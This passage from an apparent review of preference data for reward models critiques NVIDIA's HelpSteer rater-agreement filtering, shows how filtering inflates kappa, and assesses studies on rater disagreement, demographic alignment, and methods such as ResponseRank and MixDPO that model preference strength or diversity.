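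If five raters label a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three labels are 1, 2 and 2. These average 1.67, so the final label is 2, which means the second response is better. Two of the five raters preferred the first response, but their labels have no effect on the result. An average of all five would be 0.4, which rounds to a tie, and the pair would not have entered training.

The pair even gets extra weight. NVIDIA trains its reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference:

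loss = m · log(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here A is the preferred response and m is 1, 2 or 3. A three-to-two split therefore counts twice as much as a pair where all five raters agreed that one response was slightly better.

These rules also ensure that every pair used in training has three labels in favour of the same response, whatever the other one or two raters thought. Three labels that disagree about which response is better can pass the third step only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the fifth step removes the pair.

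*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes nearly the same procedure for the earlier dataset. The procedure removed about 10% of pairs because their labels were too far apart and 22% of the rest because they were ties, leaving about 70% for training.

### What a kappa of 0.890 measures

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 and call it strong agreement. But they calculated it after removing outlying labels and the most divisive pairs. The earlier dataset shows how much difference this makes:

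| Labels in HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| After keeping the closest three and dropping wide spreads | 0.843 |
| After dropping ties as well | 0.878 |

Only the first figure describes how much the raters agreed. The filter would produce a high kappa even from meaningless labels. If three raters each picked one of the six numbers at random, without reading the responses, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would have a spread of two points or less. Among those 60, weighted kappa is about 0.83 (or 0.76 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart).

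NVIDIA's raters were not guessing. Their kappa before filtering was well above zero, and the limit on spread removed only about a tenth of their pairs, whereas it would remove 72% of pairs rated at random. The share of pairs removed is therefore more informative than the kappa of those that remain.

Wang and colleagues credit HelpSteer3's high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and this processing. Determining how much recruitment contributed would require the kappa for the unfiltered data. They also compare their 0.890 with the older dataset's 0.878, but the 0.890 appears to include ties, so the older dataset's 0.843 is the fairer comparison.

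The unfiltered 0.489 is also not comparable with the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for HelpSteer2 in their study of diverging preferences. NVIDIA's raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 and then compared the two. The 0.389 comes from differences between the scores, and the 0.489 from the direct comparisons. The two sets of answers contain different information, since the comparisons still gave a winner 45.5% of the time when two responses had the same final helpfulness score.

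### Two vendors, two patterns

Scale AI supplied the raters for HelpSteer3's general, science and code parts, and a company called Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Final labels cluster around −2 and 2 in the three Scale AI parts, but around 0 in the multilingual part. Under NVIDIA's rules, the cluster around 0 means that raters often disagreed about which response was slightly better.

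Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. They came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, while the general and science prompts came from a newer collection called WildChat. Comparing all the datasets makes both explanations less convincing:

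| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Both patterns appeared with Scale AI's raters and with prompts from ShareGPT. To isolate the effect of the vendor, NVIDIA would have to give the same pairs to both groups of raters.

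The reward models trained on these parts also differed on RM-Bench, a test in which one of two responses contains a deliberate error. When both responses were short, a model trained on the English parts and one trained on the multilingual part were each right about 85% of the time. When the response with the error was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The English model had apparently learned to favour longer responses. The raters, languages and prompts all differed between the parts, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters alone.

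### The case for filtering

Contradictory labels can harm a reward model. If two very similar pairs carry opposite labels, a flexible model can fit both only by relying on an incidental difference, such as length or formatting. Many contradictions are also simple mistakes. NVIDIA's researchers write that a wide spread of labels suggests either that the task is too subjective or that raters missed something important.

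Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 to write a critique before giving a score reached up to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Among standard reward models, which output only a score, the best results were 82.4% and 73.7%, from two different models trained on HelpSteer3. The best earlier reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on HelpSteer2-Preference, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%, so the new data accounts for only about five points of each gain over the earlier models. Both datasets had gone through similar filters, so filtering can't explain those five points.

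A comparison with a third dataset, Skywork-Preference, is more favourable to careful cleaning. The same starting model scored only 73.6% and 64.9% after training on Skywork's about 80,000 pairs, lower than after training on the roughly 7,000 filtered pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in who judged the pairs, so the advantage may not come from filtering out disagreement.

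In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cleaned a much larger dataset, keeping 26 million of 40 million public preference pairs. People first checked a small set, using written guidelines for each pair. AI models then labelled more pairs, using those human judgments as examples, and the researchers trained a reward model on the results. This model helped sort the remaining millions of pairs, automatically accepting any whose label it already predicted with high confidence. One of the final models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open model almost nine times its size.

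These results are good evidence that cleaning helps reward models recognise better answers. They are weaker evidence about disagreement, because most of the benchmarks have one right answer per question, so a model can ignore a minority's taste without scoring lower. A sincere but unusual preference is also as likely as a misclick to fail Liu and colleagues' confidence check.

### Whether divided pairs are worth keeping

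*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) is an older experiment that tested the effect of agreement levels directly. It used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, some of which many people had judged. The vote was 22 to 0 on one pair and 11 to 11 on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. One model used the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a set chosen to cover the range of agreement, and one a random sample.

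The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained on unanimous pairs learns only easy distinctions.

They also checked how well each model's rewards matched experts' ratings of other summaries. A correlation of 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order:

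| Agreement in the training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Here the full range has no overall advantage. Its average correlation is 0.57, the same as for the pairs with the highest agreement, and the random sample does best with 0.63. The choice of pairs did affect which qualities the model learned, with unanimous pairs improving factual consistency more and mixed ones improving relevance more. With only 2,000 pairs per model and a single task, the exact order could easily change, but the most divided pairs clearly gave poor results.

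Divided pairs may still be useful despite that result. When a vote is 11 to 11, any choice of winner is arbitrary, but training on the vote shares would still teach the model that the two rewards should be about equal. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating worked better than voting, which also suggests that divided pairs are useful, though differences in dataset size complicate the comparison.

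Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for removing pairs with a small preference difference. They use "diversity" to mean variation in the size of that difference, not variety among raters. They note that a single label treats a 60/40 preference as if it were 100/0. Collecting enough labels to fix this would be very expensive, because estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 97 labels per pair.

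They measure the resulting error in the loss. If a share p of people would choose response A and the label says A, the squared error for that pair is

(1 − p)² · (rA − rB)²

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should keep pairs with a high and consistent p, but they average the two factors separately even though the factors depend on each other. A reward model that fits a pair on which raters split evenly gives both responses the same reward, which makes the error zero, so the formula alone doesn't justify dropping such pairs.

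They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's 2022 data, removed the pairs whose two responses it gave similar rewards, and trained again. As a check, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. It matched the human label 83% of the time for the top fifth of pairs by reward gap, and less than half the time for the bottom fifth. The gap therefore helps to find doubtful labels.

They report better models after this filtering, but one of their main measures, "calibrated accuracy", is weak evidence. This is the accuracy a reward model would have if its reward gaps were correct, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident. They also found that language models trained with the filtered data won more comparisons, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Nobody asked a second person about any pair, so the study can't show whether the removed pairs contained mistakes or real differences of opinion.

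Removing a pair of responses that raters disagreed on does not make the reward model neutral about it. The model will still have to score similar responses later, and it will do so by extending what it learned from pairs on which raters agreed.

### When agreement is the goal

Whether developers should want convergence depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, like members of a small legislature, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent.

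| Role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement between raters a fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | No |
| Authority | A random, representative group | No |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first role because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role, since the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Neither project fits its role completely. OpenAI, for instance, told raters to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but left open whether to apply the company's standards,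 the public's or their own. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little.

According to Coyne, a varied group of raters has authority only if the developer accepts its decisions as binding, even those the developer disagrees with. Few companies are likely to promise this for every question, and Coyne doesn't think they should. A developer can reasonably choose its chatbot's tone, because no one else has a strong claim to decide it. The public has a stronger claim to decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

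NVIDIA's filter applies the same rule to all of these questions. Dropping outliers makes sense when raters disagree about whether a program works, because some of them are probably wrong. But when they disagree about which of two stories is more engaging, there may be no mistake to remove. Yet Wang and colleagues use engaging stories as an example of why AI developers still need human feedback, since no program can check whether a story is engaging.

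Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and treating each according to its role. NVIDIA already collects much of the data this would require, because its raters score correctness, clarity, complexity and length separately before comparing the responses. It could filter the correctness scores and keep every style label. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of whose judgment to use.

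## Tests of what reward models learn from divided raters

A reward model may fail to reflect disagreement even if its developers keep every conflicting label. To check, researchers need to compare the model's scores with the full range of opinion among many people who judged the same responses. MultiPref's four raters per pair give only a rough idea of that range. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each item.

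### Twenty-five opinions on each response

They chose 50 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a two-sentence advertisement for mobile car detailing. For each request, they sorted many models' answers into 15 clusters and took one from each so that raters saw a varied set. In one task, 25 people scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall quality, which gave 18,750 scores. In the other, 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses per request and marked the two as similar or one as slightly or much better, which gave 12,500 labels.

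All 2,296 raters spoke English as their first language, and about 85% were US, British or Canadian nationals. Each gave about 14 labels on average, so the data can show how raters split over a response but not much about any one rater's preferences.

Raters often disagreed. The entropy of the labels was usually towards the high end, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options. However, entropy counts "much better" and "slightly better" as different answers. If all 25 raters preferred the same response, but about half called it "much better" and the rest "slightly better", the entropy would still be about 1 bit.

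Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human judgment with three kinds of model score: the perplexity of each response under 56 language models, the scores of six reward models that rank highly on the benchmark RewardBench, and the ratings of four AI judges. They repeated the comparison on responses that people considered similar in quality. The table gives the average correlation for the language models and for the reward models, and the correlation for the best AI judge, GPT-4o with an overall quality rubric.

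| Human judgments | Language models | Reward models | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all 750 responses | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Scores, 598 responses left after removing outliers | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Comparisons, all 500 pairs | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons, 300 most similar pairs | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

On comparisons, the probability a language model assigned to a text tracked human preference about twice as closely as the average reward model's score did. One reward model, from the Tulu 3 project, reached 0.40, but the other five were between 0.05 and 0.25. A high rank on RewardBench is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model predicts human preference on open-ended questions.

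Correlations were also lower on the items that divided raters most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of model are less well calibrated when responses are about equally good or people disagree.

### Why the correlations fall

A correlation normally shrinks when the range of scores shrinks, even if the model is just as good. If r is the correlation on all the items, and u is the spread of human scores in a subset divided by their spread in the full set, the expected correlation in the subset is

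r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and half the spread, r′ is about 0.28.

Selecting responses of similar quality narrows the spread by design. The appendix to the study reports results for several ways of finding the most tightly grouped responses in the whole pool. If the average human scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives a rough prediction for each subset:

| Share of responses kept | Predicted correlation for reward models | Reported correlation |
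|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18–0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18–0.24 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10–0.16 |

The narrower range is enough to explain the whole fall. The alternative selection methods don't rule this out, because they all choose responses with similar scores.

One comparison in the appendix supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the most similar 40% of responses within each request, instead of across the whole pool, scores still varied between requests, so the overall range stayed wider. The reward models' correlation was 0.28–0.33, hardly lower than before, although the AI judges' correlation fell from about 0.31 to 0.21–0.24. Comparisons of pairs are a better test, because reward models learn only to compare answers to the same request. In those comparisons, the reward models' correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.09, which is also what the formula predicts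 if the 300 most similar pairs are the 60% with the smallest average preference.

The results on disagreement have a related problem. Raters disagree most about a pair when their votes split evenly, which also puts the average preference close to zero. Likewise, ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the most disputed responses tend to have middling scores. The reward models' correlation was 0.29 for the 120 responses with the highest entropy and −0.07 for the top 30, but with only 30 responses, chance alone can move a correlation by almost 0.4 in either direction. When the researchers measured disagreement by the share of raters outside the majority, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.38, so there was no fall.

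The reward models' correlation of 0.20 across all pairs is still low. To judge the models more fairly, researchers could split the 25 raters into two halves and correlate the halves' average scores on each subset. If that correlation fell as steeply as the models' did, near-ties would be hard for anyone to rank.

A model could also match the average perfectly without representing any disagreement. Jiang and colleagues chose the average because they want reward models to recognise that several responses can be equally good. To test whether a model represents disagreement, they would have to compthe spread of ratings it predicts with the 25 individual ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attempted something similar in their study of diverging preferences, with three to five raters per item. Those 25 ratings would allow a much more precise test.

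### Whose preferences reward models match

Another way to study reward models is to compare their scores with the opinions of different groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys and on data from PRISM. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the rewards into shares:

share of answer i = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

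The audit compares these shares with each group's real answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group. The match with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But on the US surveys, the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

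Some of this pattern may come from the measure. Suppose 60% of a group choose one of two answers. A reward model that scores both answers equally predicts a 50/50 split, a match of 0.90. One that correctly gives the more popular answer a reward 3 points higher predicts about 95/5, a match of only 0.65. The measure therefore favours models with small reward gaps. If most of the models predicted fairly even splits, they would all match groups whose answers are spread out best, whatever those groups believe, and groups that mostly answer alike worst. Adding a model that gives every answer the same reward would show how much of the ranking this explains. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not hold for current reward models.

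A reward model can get its leanings from the language model it is built on rather than from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words related to agency (pursuing one's own goals), while those built on Google's Gemma favour words related to communion (connection with others). The underlying language models already showed the same difference before anyone trained them on preference labels. A reward model can therefore match a group's views without having learned them from that group.

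Reward models' performance also varies across cultures. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and tests cultural knowledge, values, safety and language use. One leading open model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 78.1% in German and 67.6% in Arabic. This gap doesn't show that the model favours German values, because the overall score includes factual knowledge and the questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

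Telling the reward model whose views to reflect does not seem to be an easy solution. Elle tried three kinds of prompt, including a short description of a person from the target group. The prompts had only small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow value profiles based on the World Values Survey, and it also reports significant limitations.

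### Separate rewards for different raters

A more direct approach is to give the reward model a way to represent raters who want different things. In a mixture model, each of several groups has its own reward, and the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ wₖ / (1 + exp(−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))))

where wₖ is the share of raters in group k and rₖ is that group's reward. Anonymous labels on a single pair can't distinguish such a mixture from one shared reward. Several labels from each rater can, because people in the same group will tend to make the same choices across many pairs.

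Low-rank models are more flexible. They don't put people into groups, but assume that everyone's reward combines the same few components in different proportions:

r(rater u, x, y) = Σ wᵤₖ · rₖ(x, y)

With two components, which might turn out to represent warmth and brevity, a developer needs to estimate only two weights for a new user. This takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. The method fails if a user cares about something outside the shared components, or if the developer has removed the link between labels and raters for privacy. It can also treat a rater's misreading of a criterion as personal taste, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn.

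Both approaches need labels that show how raters differ. Suppose raters fall into two equally large groups, and on a contested pair one group chooses A 80% of the time and the other chooses B 80% of the time. One label identifies a rater's group correctly 80% of the time. The majority of three labels is correct 90% of the time, and the majority of five is correct 94% of the time. Labels on uncontested pairs don't help identify the group.

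Labels that reveal raters' values may be rare in practice. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the PRISM conversations in which participants discussed their values or a controversial subject. It used an AI classifier to analyze participants' written explanations of their preferences, and only 11.4% were classified as citing agreement with their values as a reason. Each participant was asked for four such conversations, so participants would have given fewer than one such explanation on average. People may have left out values that did influence them, but fluency, factual accuracy and helpfulness also affect their choices. Explanations based on values also did not become steadily more common as the responses differed more in values.

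Tests with simulated groups avoid this difficulty. In the larger tests of MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 plays a rater with one fixed preference, so nearly every label can reveal that preference. Success in such a test is therefore weaker evidence that a method would find groups among real raters.

### Learning from the strength of agreement

Other methods keep one reward for everybody but try to learn how strong each preference is. A simple version uses the margin loss described earlier and sets a larger margin for a pair on which all four raters agree than for one on which they split three to one. This keeps some information that a majority vote would discard, but the majority's choice still gets the higher reward.

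Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of strength. Their method takes a small set of comparisons, ranks them from strongest to weakest preference, and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger gaps. For two comparisons with reward gaps s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first is the stronger and that the model has the right winner in both is

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

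If the gaps are 1.7 and 0.5, P is 0.42. If they are swapped, P is 0.17, so training favours the first arrangement. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Preference strength could be estimated in several ways, and response time is especially appealing because an interface can record it without extra work. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Response times might also show whether a disagreement is firm. Two raters who quickly choose opposite responses probably both have strong preferences, while two who hesitate may both be close to indifferent. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares each response time only with the same person's other times.

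In simulations, response times let ResponseRank match the standard model with 61–83% of the data, but they did not help on MultiPref, where real people had judged the responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as explaining each choice, obscured the link between response time and strength of preference. A simpler task might work better, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people's choices about kidney patients were less stable when they took longer to make.

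A reward model that used agreement among MultiPref's four raters scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard model on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark of reward models. It also matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the strength of preference that raters stated themselves added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

This is good evidence that the amount of agreement among raters contains useful information, but it doesn't show that the reward model serves the minority better. The MultiPref test had a single winner per pair, so a model that learned more about the majority's preferences would score higher. ResponseRank also treats a split vote as a weak preference, even when the dissenting raters feel strongly, and it discards ties.

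### Letting preference strength vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat strength as something that varies across labels but that nobody observes. Standard DPO assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg))

where g measures how far training has raised the model's relative preference for A over B, and β is a fixed number that controls how firmly choices follow g. MixDPO replaces β with a distribution of positive values and averages the probability over it. Training adjusts this distribution along with the language model.

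The distribution of β changes how much the model learns from labels that contradict it. Suppose β is 0.02 for half of the labels and 0.2 for the rest, so that it averages 0.11. When g is 0, each label pulls on the model as strongly as it would with β fixed at 0.11. But when the model favours B by 20 and a rater chooses A, the pull is only about a fifth as strong as it would be with the fixed β. This helps if the rater misclicked, but MixDPO reduces the influence of a label just as much when it expresses a firm minority view.

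MixDPO also can't represent people who want opposite things. Since β is always positive, the model favours the same response at every preference strength. And the distribution of β is the same for every rater and prompt, so the model doesn't learn who feels strongly or about what.

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on human labels from PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's 2022 data, using two small language models. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance for one, Pythia-2.8B. They also measured the preference margin, which is how much more probability the trained model assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one. With standard DPO, this margin was often lower for education groups with few members. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin when demographic groups were weighted equally, and kept it about the same or better when comparisons were weighted equally.

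These tests use real people's choices, but a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean the model predicts more of them correctly. In DPO, β also limits how far the model moves from its starting point, so a smaller β can produce larger margins even if the model predicts each group's choices no better. The tests ran standard DPO only at β = 0.1. A clearer test would compare MixDPO with standard DPO at several values of β and count how many choices each predicts correctly in each group.

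The spread of β values learned in training is also hard to interpret. Imai and colleagues see it as a measure of variation in preference strength and report the largest gains where the spread is widest. But if each pair has only one label, inconsistent raters or a mixture of easy and difficult pairs could also produce a wide spread.

### How much variety these methods have recovered

Tests on real raters have shown models recovering only a little of the raters' disagreement. ResponseRank and MixDPO improved accuracy or average margins, neither of which measures how much disagreement a model reproduces. The diverging-preferences study came closer to measuring this, but its detectors were only moderately better than guessing at finding contested pairs. Only Agarwal and colleagues report a proportion. Their language models kept 18–30% of the variation between countries, a figure that leaves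 out disagreement within each country.

Part of the difficulty is that studies have different aims. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects up to October 2026. Only 29 met their requirement to state both what a model should do with disagreement and which real population it should reflect. They also point out that predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents a population, and that matching a population does not guarantee a good answer for any one user.

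A more informative measure for personalised reward models would compare their accuracy on new labels from the same raters with the accuracy of a single shared reward and the highest accuracy that the raters' own consistency allows. In the contested kidney choice studied by Boerstler and colleagues, for example, always predicting the more popular patient would be right 53% of the time, while predicting each person's usual choice would be right 86% of the time. A method that reached 70% would recover about half of the possible improvement. Preference datasets rarely repeat items, so researchers usually can't calculate this upper limit for judgments of AI responses.
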